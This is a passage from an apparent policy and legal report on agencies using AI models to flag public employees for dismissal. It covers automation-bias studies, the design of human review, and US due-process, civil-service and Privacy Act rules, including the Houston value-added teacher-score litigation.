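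Professional recruiters can also become less careful as the AI advising them gets better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and were less accurate than those with the worse one. This weakens the argument that stronger models make human review safer, because reviewers have little reason to keep checking a model that is nearly always right and so are more likely to miss its remaining errors.

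Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the whole scan, while an official with five bullet points and a score has very little to check the score against.

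The most relevant experiments on public employees are less discouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants a scenario about renewing teachers' contracts. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert, nor did 1,345 civil servants in a later experiment. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them wary. So the problem may be deference to advice in general. A personnel specialist's recommendation could have the same effect, but a language model can issue 6,700 recommendations in a day and a specialist can't.

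A reviewer is most useful when they have information the model lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. This suggests that a flagged employee's own manager should do the first review, rather than an official in headquarters who has never seen the work. The manager may be prejudiced, so somebody else should check that review.

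### Explanations, training and time

Showing the reviewer an explanation can make the review worse. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation gives the reviewer a reason to agree. The NEH's acting chair did notice that ChatGPT's rationales made no sense, but many were absurd, and a current model would write more plausible ones.

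General training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors given error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those given advice with deliberate errors in some cases scored 73.3%. Because every doctor had the training, we can't tell from the trial how much it helped, but a good deal of the problem remained. OMB's requirement to train operators is sensible, but it can't be the main safeguard.

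More time seems to help people move away from a wrong suggestion. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that giving people longer to decide weakened their anchoring on the AI's answer (the tendency to stay close to the first answer they saw). But the effect of time pressure varies between people and tools. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that those who tended to over-rely on AI used its help differently from those who didn't.

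The most promising change is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's took no longer over the task but were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. The method therefore makes people more independent but somewhat less accurate when the AI is good. That is acceptable for dismissals, because wrongly keeping an employee usually does less harm than wrongly dismissing one.

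### What a real review would involve

An official who reads only the five bullet points given to the model can only check how the model interpreted them. To find out whether the verdict is wrong, the official needs the rest of the file, such as case records, earlier appraisals, the supervisor's notes and any explanation for a bad month.

The longer the list of recommendations, the less time an official has to read each person's file. An official who has four hours to review 1,000 recommendations can spend about 14 seconds on each. An agency should therefore work out how many files its officials can read properly and limit the list to that number, even if the model's cut-off would put more people on it.

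The official also needs the power to say no, which the NEH's acting chair lacked in practice. Even with formal authority, an official will find it easier to agree if accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written memo to a superior. Requiring written reasons from the file for both outcomes would remove that difference. Managers also shouldn't have targets for how many flags they confirm.

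An official who is sent only flagged files already knows the model's verdict on each one, which makes it hard to form an independent view first. The agency could mix the flagged files with a similar number of unflagged ones, picked at random, and have the official rate them all before seeing the model's verdicts. This roughly doubles the reading, but it shows whether officials find more fault in the flagged files than in the others, and it gives the agency some information about poor performers the model missed.

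Finally, the agency should record how often officials reject the model's flags. In the earlier example of 100,000 employees, only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags were right, so careful officials would reject most of them. The table assumes that officials mistakenly clear 10% of the correctly flagged employees.

| Share of wrong flags that officials catch | Share of all flags they reject | Acceptable employees still flagged | Share of remaining flags that are right |
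|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3,920 | 29% |
| 50% | 39% | 2,450 | 40% |
| 80% | 61% | 980 | 62% |
| 95% | 72% | 245 | 87% |

Even officials who caught four wrong flags in five would leave 980 acceptable employees on the list. In this example, a careful agency would reject well over half of its model's flags, and its leaders might see that as a waste of money or a sign of stubborn managers. A rejection rate of 2% would be much more alarming, because officials would be approving thousands of wrong flags.

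If officials rarely reject the model's flags, the model may be excellent or the officials may not be reading the files, and the agency can't tell which from the rejection rate unless it knows how accurate the model is. It can find out by occasionally slipping in the file of an employee whose work a separate panel has already found acceptable, with a false flag attached, and counting how many officials reject the flag. Somebody would have to withdraw those flags before they reached the employee or the personnel record.

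## What the law requires before a public employee is dismissed

A dismissal can be unlawful even after a careful review of a model's flags if the agency skips a step the law requires. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is unlawful, such as race or sex. Many public employees instead have tenure once they finish a probationary period, and the agency then needs a legally recognised reason to dismiss them and has to follow a set procedure.

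### Why a tenured job is property

The Constitution bars the federal government and the states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes a job that a statute entitles the holder to keep. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court found such an entitlement in an Ohio law that let certain public employees keep their jobs "during good behavior and efficient service".

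James Loudermill, a school security guard, said on his job application that he had no felony convictions. His employer discovered one for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without hearing his explanation that he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. The Court held that, before dismissal, a tenured employee must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence, and a chance to respond. This first hearing can be short. Because Ohio law provided a full hearing afterwards, it only had to establish whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the charges were true and justified dismissal.

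In *Loudermill*, the Court held that a legislature may choose whether to give tenure, but the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for taking it away. It rejected one school board's argument that a legislature that grants tenure can also decide how to end it. An agency therefore couldn't satisfy *Loudermill* by adopting a rule that a low score from a model is enough procedure for dismissal.

A payroll clerk whose notice reads "the system rated your work non-critical" learns the result but not what she did wrong or what evidence the agency has. If the notice reads "in May you processed 14 timesheets late", she can use the log to show that they reached her late.

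Two justices wanted stronger protection when the facts are in dispute. Thurgood Marshall would have let employees cross-examine witnesses before their pay stopped, and William Brennan thought some employees would need a chance to challenge the source of an accusation. The nearest equivalent for a model would be letting the clerk rerun it on a corrected report, which the majority's rule doesn't guarantee before dismissal.

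### The risk of error as something to measure

How much procedure is due depends on a balance that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping a man's disability benefits. Courts weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

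The first factor weighs heavily for an employee because the Court has often recognised the severity of losing one's livelihood. On the third factor, the Court in *Loudermill* considered hearing the employee a small burden and noted that an agency can suspend a dangerous employee with pay. An agency with thousands of flagged employees could argue that it lacks the resources to hear them all, but their number depends on the cut-off the agency chose.

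The middle factor is the one an evaluation of a model can measure, if it uses the right denominator. In *Mathews*, the two sides quoted very different error rates for the same system. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but only 12.2% of all denials. This second figure fell to 3.3% without the reversals made at the earlier reconsideration stage.

The same choice arises in the earlier example of 100,000 employees, in which a model wrongly flagged 4,900 acceptable people. That is 4.9% of the workforce, the figure a vendor would prefer to quote, but 73% of the 6,700 flags. If every flag led to dismissal, the 73% would correspond to the Court's 12.2%, because both are error rates among people who lost something.

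An evaluation can also estimate the value of a safeguard. In the same example, if officials caught four in five of the wrong flags, wrong flags would fall from 73% to 38% of the list. A court weighing the value of human review could use such an estimate instead of relying on intuition, provided the agency had tested its officials as well as its model.

The Court called reversal rates relevant but not controlling, and warned that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. Reversal rates miss errors against people who never appeal. Checking a random sample of verdicts against a reference standard (the best independent judgement available) avoids that problem. Another limit is harder to remove, because the Court judges risk over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A model that was accurate about most staff but persistently wrong about non-native writers might still pass the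 Court's test. Those employees would probably have to rely on discrimination law.

In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a mostly written procedure for disability benefits partly because decisions usually turned on reports by medical specialists who had examined the person. Recipients also got a summary of the evidence, and their representatives could see the whole file. A model given five bullet points hasn't examined anyone's work, which is a reason to require more procedure than in *Mathews*.

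### Standards of proof on the three federal routes

Congress has given most tenured federal employees more protection than the constitutional minimum. The details depend on why the agency is dismissing the employee. If the employee appeals, usually to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the agency has to prove its case.

| Reason | Law | What the agency must prove | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
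| Poor performance | 5 U.S.C. chapter 43 | The work fell below a known standard on a critical part of the job, even after a chance to improve | Substantial evidence |
| Misconduct or inefficiency | 5 U.S.C. chapter 75 | The charge is true, dismissal promotes the efficiency of the service, and the penalty is reasonable | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Abolished job | Reduction-in-force rules, 5 CFR part 351 | The agency had a genuine organisational reason and ranked its staff correctly | Preponderance of the evidence at the MSPB; OPM hears appeals over notices since 2 September 2026 |

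A preponderance of the evidence means that the claim is more likely true than not. Substantial evidence is a lower standard, which an agency meets if a reasonable person might accept its evidence as adequate, even though other reasonable people might disagree. Both standards require far less than the 90% certainty an agency would need if a wrongful dismissal did nine times as much harm as a missed poor performer. The law partly compensates for this by requiring notice, time and a right of reply.

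A flag alone from the model in the example couldn't meet the preponderance standard, because only 27% of the model's flags were right. It would be hard to call such a flag adequate even under the lower standard. A much better model's flags might be right 95% of the time, but that probability still wouldn't be a reason about the particular employee, which the statutes also require.

### Poor performance

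Chapter 43 sets out the route in five steps.

1. The agency tells employees their performance standards and the critical elements of their jobs at the start of the appraisal period. As far as feasible, the standards must permit accurate evaluation on objective, job-related criteria.
2. If someone's work on a critical element is unacceptable, the agency helps them improve and gives them an opportunity to show acceptable performance.
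3. If the work remains unacceptable, the agency gives 30 days' written notice that identifies specific instances of poor performance and the critical element each one involves.
4. The employee, who may have a lawyer or other representative, answers orally and in writing.
5. The agency issues a written decision that specifies the instances it relied on, all from the year before the notice. Unless the head of the agency proposed the dismissal, someone senior to the proposing official must agree to it.

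A model could reasonably help at the third step by searching records for late timesheets or overdue inspections. Unlike a score of 2 out of 5, each result would be a specific instance that the manager and employee could check.

Under the first step, an agency can't dismiss an employee for failing a criterion that nobody announced. If a clerk's standards concern accuracy and deadlines, the agency can't dismiss her under chapter 43 for being "non-critical", a label that also describes her job rather than how well she does it. An agency could make the weekly report a critical element, but it would then have to show that writing such reports is an important part of payroll work, so that it doesn't dismiss competent clerks just because they write poorly.

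A flag used only to start the improvement period is still part of the case. In *Santos v. NASA* (2021), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews most MSPB decisions, held that an agency must also show that the employee's work was unacceptable before that period began. A manager who opened the file only because of the flag would therefore have to find evidence of unacceptable work from the months before the flag.

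Agencies rarely dismiss people under chapter 43. OPM and MSPB's *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), a joint proposal to change the procedures, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that agencies dismissed only 280 people this way in 2013. Dismissing a poor performer could take six months to a year. Of those dismissed, 45% appealed, and the appeals took another 243 days on average. These figures support the complaint that the process is slow, but much of the time is given to employees to improve and to reply, and a model that reads faster can't shorten that.

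The proposal would streamline these procedures. It would also restrict settlements in which an agency agrees to remove evidence of poor performance from an employee's official record. Such settlements can hide real problems from the next agency. They are also one way an employee can avoid carrying a doubtful rating to the next job, so restricting them would make accurate ratings more important.

### Misconduct or inefficiency

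Under chapter 75, an agency can dismiss a tenured employee "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". It must normally give at least 30 days' written notice with specific reasons. The employee has at least seven days to answer, and may submit documents and have a representative. The agency must then give the employee a written decision with specific reasons.

Agencies may also use chapter 75 for poor performance. They then don't have to offer an improvement period, but they have to meet the higher standard of proof. An agency in a hurry might use chapter 75 to dismiss people a model had flagged, but the flag would be less useful there because the MSPB would expect proof of each charge.

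The most direct legal obstacle to a hidden score is *Stone v. FDIC* (1999), in which the Federal Circuit held that an agency violates due process if the deciding official receives new and material information that the employee has had no chance to answer. A model's verdict that reached the official but not the employee could break this rule. A score such as "91% likely to be unacceptable" does not appear in the employee's timesheets and could easily influence the official, which weakens the argument an agency might make that the verdict only repeated what the employee had already seen in the records.

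Even if the charge stands, dismissal may be too harsh a penalty. For decades the MSPB expected agencies to consider 12 factors from its 1981 decision in *Douglas v. Veterans Administration*, including the seriousness of the offence, the employee's past record, the penalties others received for the same thing, and whether a lesser penalty would work. Under its *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026), the MSPB no longer requires this and instead considers whether the penalty is within "the tolerable limits of reasonableness" in all the circumstances. According to Tully Rinckey's *What to Know About the MSPB’s New Penalty Review Rule*, the change took effect on 5 October 2026 and covers appeals filed from then on.

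Many of the roughly 676 public comments on the rule called the new test vague. Some predicted that managers would no longer have to explain why they chose dismissal over a warning. The MSPB considered the old list of 12 factors rigid. FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals* notes that employees can still raise any of those factors that matter to their case. But the rule presumes that a penalty is reasonable if it doesn't exceed the maximum reasonable one.

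The critics' concern is reasonable when a model recommends the penalty. Having to address an employee's 20 years of good service would have made an official consider something that a short prompt might leave out. Under the new test, the employee is more likely to have to raise her service herself. The agency must still disclose in its notice any aggravating factor it intends to rely on. If a model's summary of her disciplinary history will count against her, the agency has to tell her what allegations it contains.

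### Abolished jobs

A reduction in force removes posts, and the people in them haven't necessarily done anything wrong. OPM proposed new rules for these layoffs in March 2026 (*Reduction in Force*, 2026), and the final version took effect on 2 September. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026) explains how they work.

The agency needs a reason such as lack of work, a shortage of funds or a reorganisation. It groups interchangeable jobs within part of the organisation, ranks the people who hold them and releases those at the bottom. Employees normally get 60 days' notice, or at least 30 with OPM's approval. They can inspect the ranking and the completed records the agency used.

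Length of service used to be the main factor in ranking employees for federal layoffs, but performance ratings now come first, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Proposes Revisions to Regulations Governing Federal Layoffs*. Each of an employee's last three ratings earns 7 points for "outstanding", 5 for the next level down, 3 for "fully successful" and none for anything lower. Veterans with preference get 3 extra points, or 5 if they have a serious service-connected disability. Type of tenure and then length of service are used only to break ties.

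Suppose two payroll clerks have permanent tenure and no veterans' preference. The first has 20 years' service and three "fully successful" ratings, worth 9 points. The second has six years' service, two "fully successful" ratings and one rating at the next level up, worth 11 points in total. If the agency abolishes one of the two jobs, the first clerk loses hers. If her manager had rated her one level higher in any one of those years, the two would have tied and she would have kept her job because of her longer service. A model that influenced a manager to change a rating by one level could therefore determine who is laid off two years later, when nobody would remember its influence.

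OPM's 40% cap on high ratings makes such differences matter more. If at least 60% of staff get "fully successful" each year, many of them will have the same 9 points, and a single high rating will put someone ahead of them. OPM expects the smaller group of high performers to receive bigger bonuses, Federal News Network reported. The cap may make top ratings more meaningful, but it also gives managers a reason to ask a model to choose between equally good employees.

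A model could have even more influence on which posts the agency abolishes. The agency has to prove that its reason was genuine and that it ranked people correctly, but not that it picked the best post to cut. An official could therefore accept a model's verdict that a job is "non-critical" with far less scrutiny than a verdict that a person is "unacceptable". If the agency plans to abolish every post in a unit within 180 days, it doesn't have to rank anyone.

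An agency can't use a reduction in force as a pretext for removing a particular employee. It would invite that accusation if it had a model compile a list of unnecessary jobs from employees' weekly accounts of their own work. An agency that wants to know which posts it needs would be safer, legally and scientifically, if it gave the model workload and staffing figures without names.

### Who has less protection

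Most new federal employees serve a probationary or trial period, often a year, during which chapters 43 and 75 generally don't protect them. They have narrow rights of appeal, and in a layoff the agency can release them without ranking them. Under an executive order of April 2025, a probationer's job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person would serve the public interest. A manager who let a model decide whom to certify would not have to meet any standard of proof.

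The court case over the mass dismissals of probationers in February 2025 shows that some limits remain. According to the litigation page of AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, the trial court banned OPM's template letter and ordered agencies to correct personnel files. A federal appeals court heard the government's appeal on 28 August 2026, and the page listed no decision by early October.

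Political appointees serve at will. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 career employees into a similar position by placing their jobs in Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for jobs that involve making or advising on policy. OPM's rule had taken effect on 9 March, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Agencies had seven days to notify affected employees, and Kupor (2026) supplied a sample termination notice in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*.

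Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 kinds of position at 54 agencies. Most are senior and many are managerial, but the list also includes epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lawyers and personnel specialists. The original estimate was that the category would cover 50,000 employees, and Bednar, a law professor, expects it to grow. The administration argues that an elected president must be able to remove officials who won't carry out the government's policies.

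Bednar argues that moving tenured staff into the schedule may itself violate due process, because it takes away their tenure without notice or a hearing. *Loudermill* gives him some support, since a government that has granted a right to continued employment can't choose just any procedure for taking it away. The government can answer that Congress lets the President exempt policy jobs. Several unions and advocacy groups had already sued when the order came out, and Bednar expects the Supreme Court to be less sympathetic to them than the lower courts. While the schedule stands, an agency could dismiss one of these employees after a model's verdict without having to prove poor performance to the MSPB.

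Even an employee without tenure has some constitutional protection. If the government publicly gives a false and stigmatising reason for a dismissal, the employee can usually demand a hearing to clear their name. A reason that stays in the file doesn't trigger this right. Loudermill lost that part of his case because he hadn't alleged that anyone had published the accusation.

The government has also dismissed some employees by citing the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of following civil-service law. *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026) reports that Jesse Furman, a federal judge, ruled against the practice in October. A dismissed immigration judge's challenge can also go ahead, according to *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026). The question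 is still open at the appellate level, where the full Federal Circuit agreed in June to hear a similar case (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the government wins, the statutory steps won't protect the employees its theory covers.

### Who hears the complaint

OPM has replaced the MSPB in deciding appeals over reductions in force, suitability (whether someone's character and conduct fit them for federal employment) and probationary dismissals, as OPM (2026) explains in a guide for agencies. OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that layoff cases with earlier notices stay with the MSPB. The MSPB also still hears ordinary appeals under chapters 43 and 75.

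OPM therefore writes the layoff rules, approves some of the agencies' choices and decides whether they followed the rules. It also promotes AI in federal personnel work. An employee who objected to a model-assisted rating would have reason to want a more independent judge, although these roles don't show that OPM's adjudicators will be unfair. Some critics have said the transfers are unconstitutional without approval from Congress.

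People outside the civil service often challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained how the facts rationally supported its choice, not whether the court would have made the same decision. An agency fails this test if it ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

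This test applies well to the weaknesses of an untested model. An agency that had never measured how many of the model's flags were wrong would have ignored an important part of the problem. If it knew that most were wrong and acted on them anyway, its explanation would run counter to the evidence. But the agency wouldn't need a perfect model, and a court would probably accept a reasonable choice between imperfect methods. The humanities grants ruling left the question open.

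Most federal employees can't take an individual dismissal straight to court on this ground. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 sets a separate route for review of each kind of personnel action. One court called this scheme "enormously complicated and subtle", according to Bloomberg Government's *OPM Reduction-in-Force Appeals Transfer Is Lawful and Necessary* (2026). The Supreme Court treats these routes as exclusive. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), it held that tenured employees must take even a constitutional challenge to their dismissal through the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) and then the Federal Circuit.

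At the end of that route, the Federal Circuit applies the same test and can overturn an MSPB decision that is arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by substantial evidence. By then the employee may have been without pay for a year. Some claims, such as discrimination, follow different routes, and a union contract may allow arbitration.

Challenges to policies have had mixed results. AFGE's list of its cases includes two that trial judges dismissed in 2025, partly on jurisdictional grounds. One challenged the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer, and the other challenged the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. AFGE's case about the probationary dismissals reached judgment. In August 2026, AFGE and three other unions sued over OPM's forced-distribution rule. A union that objected to an agency's decision to adopt a model might get into court earlier than a clerk who objected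 to her own dismissal, but this isn't certain.

### The duty to keep accurate records

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, the records a federal agency uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough "to assure fairness to the individual". Employees can generally see the records held under their names and ask for corrections. If an inadequate record leads to an adverse decision, they can sue, but they get damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

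A model's summary of an employee's work could easily break this duty. It might include an invented fact, such as a missed deadline, or omit a real one, such as a month of sick leave that didn't appear in the weekly bullets. An agency that kept using a model after testing showed that it often invented facts would have trouble describing the errors as innocent.

The verdict itself is harder to challenge, because courts have generally read the Act as a way to correct facts, not opinions or judgements, and they don't let employees use it to reargue a personnel decision. Someone can check whether an employee missed three deadlines, but a label like "non-critical" looks more like an opinion, even though no person may hold it. An employee would have a better chance if she challenged the factual errors the model relied on.

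On 20 October 2026, Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled against OPM on a different part of the Act. She found that OPM had no credible reason for giving DOGE staff access to systems holding records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. The government had argued that DOGE was modernising the systems, but earlier modernisation projects hadn't needed such access, FedScoop reported. Cote had not yet chosen a remedy, and the workers wanted her to order the deletion of any data DOGE had extracted.

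The ruling was about who may see records, not whether they were accurate. It still matters for a model judge, because somebody has to give the model the files. An agency that let an outside team run its personnel records through a model would have to show why the team needed them. The workers in Cote's case also won under the Administrative Procedure Act, on a claim based on the privacy violations, so employees can sometimes go to court over how their data was handled even when they can't go directly to court over a dismissal.

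### State and local employees

*Loudermill* covers state and local employees whose jobs count as property, but state law, local rules and contracts determine which jobs those are. Ohio's statute protected security guards and bus mechanics. Georgia made new state employees at-will from 1996, and Florida did the same for many supervisors in 2001. Two payroll clerks who did the same work in different states could have very different rights if they were dismissed on the same model's verdict.

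The federal statutes on dismissal, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Privacy Act's accuracy requirement don't apply to state and local employees. Some states have their own versions of these laws, and unions may negotiate further protection. For employees with tenure, due process is often the main federal protection. Teachers in Houston relied on it when they challenged a secret formula their school district used to score them.

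## Whether a model's explanation can serve as the reason for dismissal

The Houston teachers couldn't check the scores they received, and they needed a reason they could respond to. An employee who is given a reason knows what to dispute, which is the purpose of the notice *Loudermill* requires, and a reviewer can use the reason to compare the decision with the evidence. A language model can write reasons for almost any verdict in seconds, but those reasons help the employee and the reviewer only if they can check them against something other than the model.

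### The reasons an agency gave at the time

American courts generally judge a federal agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions in one dispute, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943 and 1947). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on what it took to be established court-made rules about people in positions of trust. The Court found that those rules didn't support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds that the Commission could have used but hadn't. The Commission then reached the same result, this time basing its explanation on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it.

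Under *Chenery*, an agency can therefore reach the same result twice, but its lawyers can't replace a bad reason with a better one in court. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that a court doesn't have to guess at them.

A similar rule protects federal employees on appeal. The housing department disciplined an employee named Do over another employee's lack of a college degree. The MSPB agreed with Do that the job didn't require a degree, but upheld the charge because she hadn't checked whether the person qualified by another route. The Federal Circuit (2019) reversed the discipline, holding that this new ground violated due process. FEDmanager's *MSPB* describes a later case in which the MSPB sent back a criminal investigator's removal because the first judge hadn't reviewed the charges solely on the agency's grounds.

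Suppose a dismissal letter copies a model's statement that a payroll clerk's duties "do not support the mission", and the hearing shows that the agency can't legally pay its staff without them. The agency can't then justify the dismissal with late timesheets that the letter never mentioned, and would have to start again with a new notice. Relying on a model's rationale without checking it is therefore a risk to the agency as well as to the clerk. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports a similar worry about regulations, that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

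*Chenery* holds the agency to its stated reason, but it doesn't require courts to check whether the official acted for that reason. Courts rarely check, because *United States v. Morgan* (1941) discourages them from questioning officials about how they reached a decision. In one exception, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence didn't match the official explanation. An agency that picked people to dismiss and then had a model write the reasons would be open to the same objection.

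### Secret scores in Houston

The court cases most similar to the use of a model as a judge concern formulas that rated schoolteachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a "value-added" system called EVAAS, which the district licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated worse than one at −1.99, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

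Student results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over three school years, 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left each year. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post before any termination hearing.

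Neither the teachers nor the district in Houston could check a teacher's score, because SAS treated its code as a trade secret and didn't show it to them. The district didn't audit the results, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but wouldn't promptly correct one. Correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

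The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, and an appeals court held that due process required giving the controllers a chance to run their own test. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case in one respect, because a drug test is a routine way to detect a substance, while experts still disputed whether EVAAS could measure effectiveness. The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith wrote that, given the district's official targets, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score.

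Smith let the procedural claim go to trial but didn't finally decide it. He rejected the other three claims: that the scores had no rational link to good teaching, that the system was too vague, and that it denied equal protection. He also defined accuracy narrowly, as a correct calculation from the right data by working software. The district won on the separate question of whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

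The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the AFT's statement, *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban applies as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016.

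A model that scores each work report separately would be easier to check than EVAAS. A clerk could repeat the run with her own report, the prompt and access to the same model, and an error in a colleague's report couldn't alter her result. If the model ranked the reports against each other, she would need her colleagues' reports too, and an error in one of them could change her result, as in Houston. Even a successful rerun would establish accuracy only in Smith's narrow sense, by showing that the system produced the verdict. It wouldn't show that the verdict was a sound measure of her work.

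### A crude scheme that survived and a single score that didn't

A Florida case shows that arguing only that a measure is bad does little to help an employee. State law required districts to rate every teacher partly on student test scores, but the main tests covered only reading and mathematics in certain grades. Districts therefore rated some teachers on their students' scores in subjects they didn't teach, and others on the whole school's results. In *Cook v. Stewart* (2014), federal judge Mark Walker wrote that he would be "hard-pressed to find anyone who would find this evaluation system fair". He still upheld it because officials could rationally believe that teachers influence learning outside their own subjects and that such ratings might encourage better teaching.

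The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Cook v. Chartrand* (2015). Neither court decided that the scores were valid. Walker also didn't address whether a teacher facing dismissal could demand the means to check a score, the claim that survived in Houston.

Smith's opinion quotes a Tennessee ruling that shows how weak this kind of review can be. The judge reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be good enough for a teacher rating, since a civil trial needs only 51%. But a confidence level describes how often a statistical method captures the true value over many uses. It is not the chance that a particular teacher is ineffective, which also depends on how common ineffective teachers are.

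Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York, did better by challenging one unexplained result. The state's formula gave her 14 points out of 20 for 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 for 2013–14, although her students' results were similar and they met the state's standards at about twice the average rate in both years. High-scoring students also had little room to improve. One student with a very high third-grade mathematics score got 64 questions right and two wrong the next year. Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for that student because the formula had predicted an even higher score.

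The state's expert replied that the formula measured growth rather than achievement, and that 26 of Lederman's 32 students had done less well than similar students elsewhere. The distinction is fair, but it didn't explain the fall from 14 to 1. In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), the Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court despite its name, threw out the score as arbitrary and capricious. The judge was most troubled that the state fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, so that 7% would be "ineffective" however much students improved.

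The judge didn't strike down the formula, because the state had already suspended its use for employment decisions and promised a new one. Nobody had dismissed Lederman or cut her pay. The ruling applied New York law, so it doesn't bind federal agencies. But an employee could still use its reasoning if a model update changed her verdict from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" while her work stayed the same. She could show the two results and ask the agency to explain the difference.

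### Advice the employee never saw

In *Stone v. FDIC* (1999), the Federal Circuit vacated a decision that had upheld the removal of Milton Stone, a bank examiner. The official who decided Stone's case had privately received two memoranda urging his removal, one from the person who proposed it and one from a third employee. Stone learned about them only during his appeal. The official swore that he would have removed Stone even without them.

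The court listed three things to consider when deciding whether private information is new and material enough to violate due process: whether it was new or merely cumulative, whether the employee knew of it and could respond, and whether it was likely to put undue pressure on the official. If there was a violation, the agency must cancel the removal, even if it can show that the outcome would have been the same, but it may start a new one. The court sent the case back to the MSPB to decide whether the memoranda met this test.

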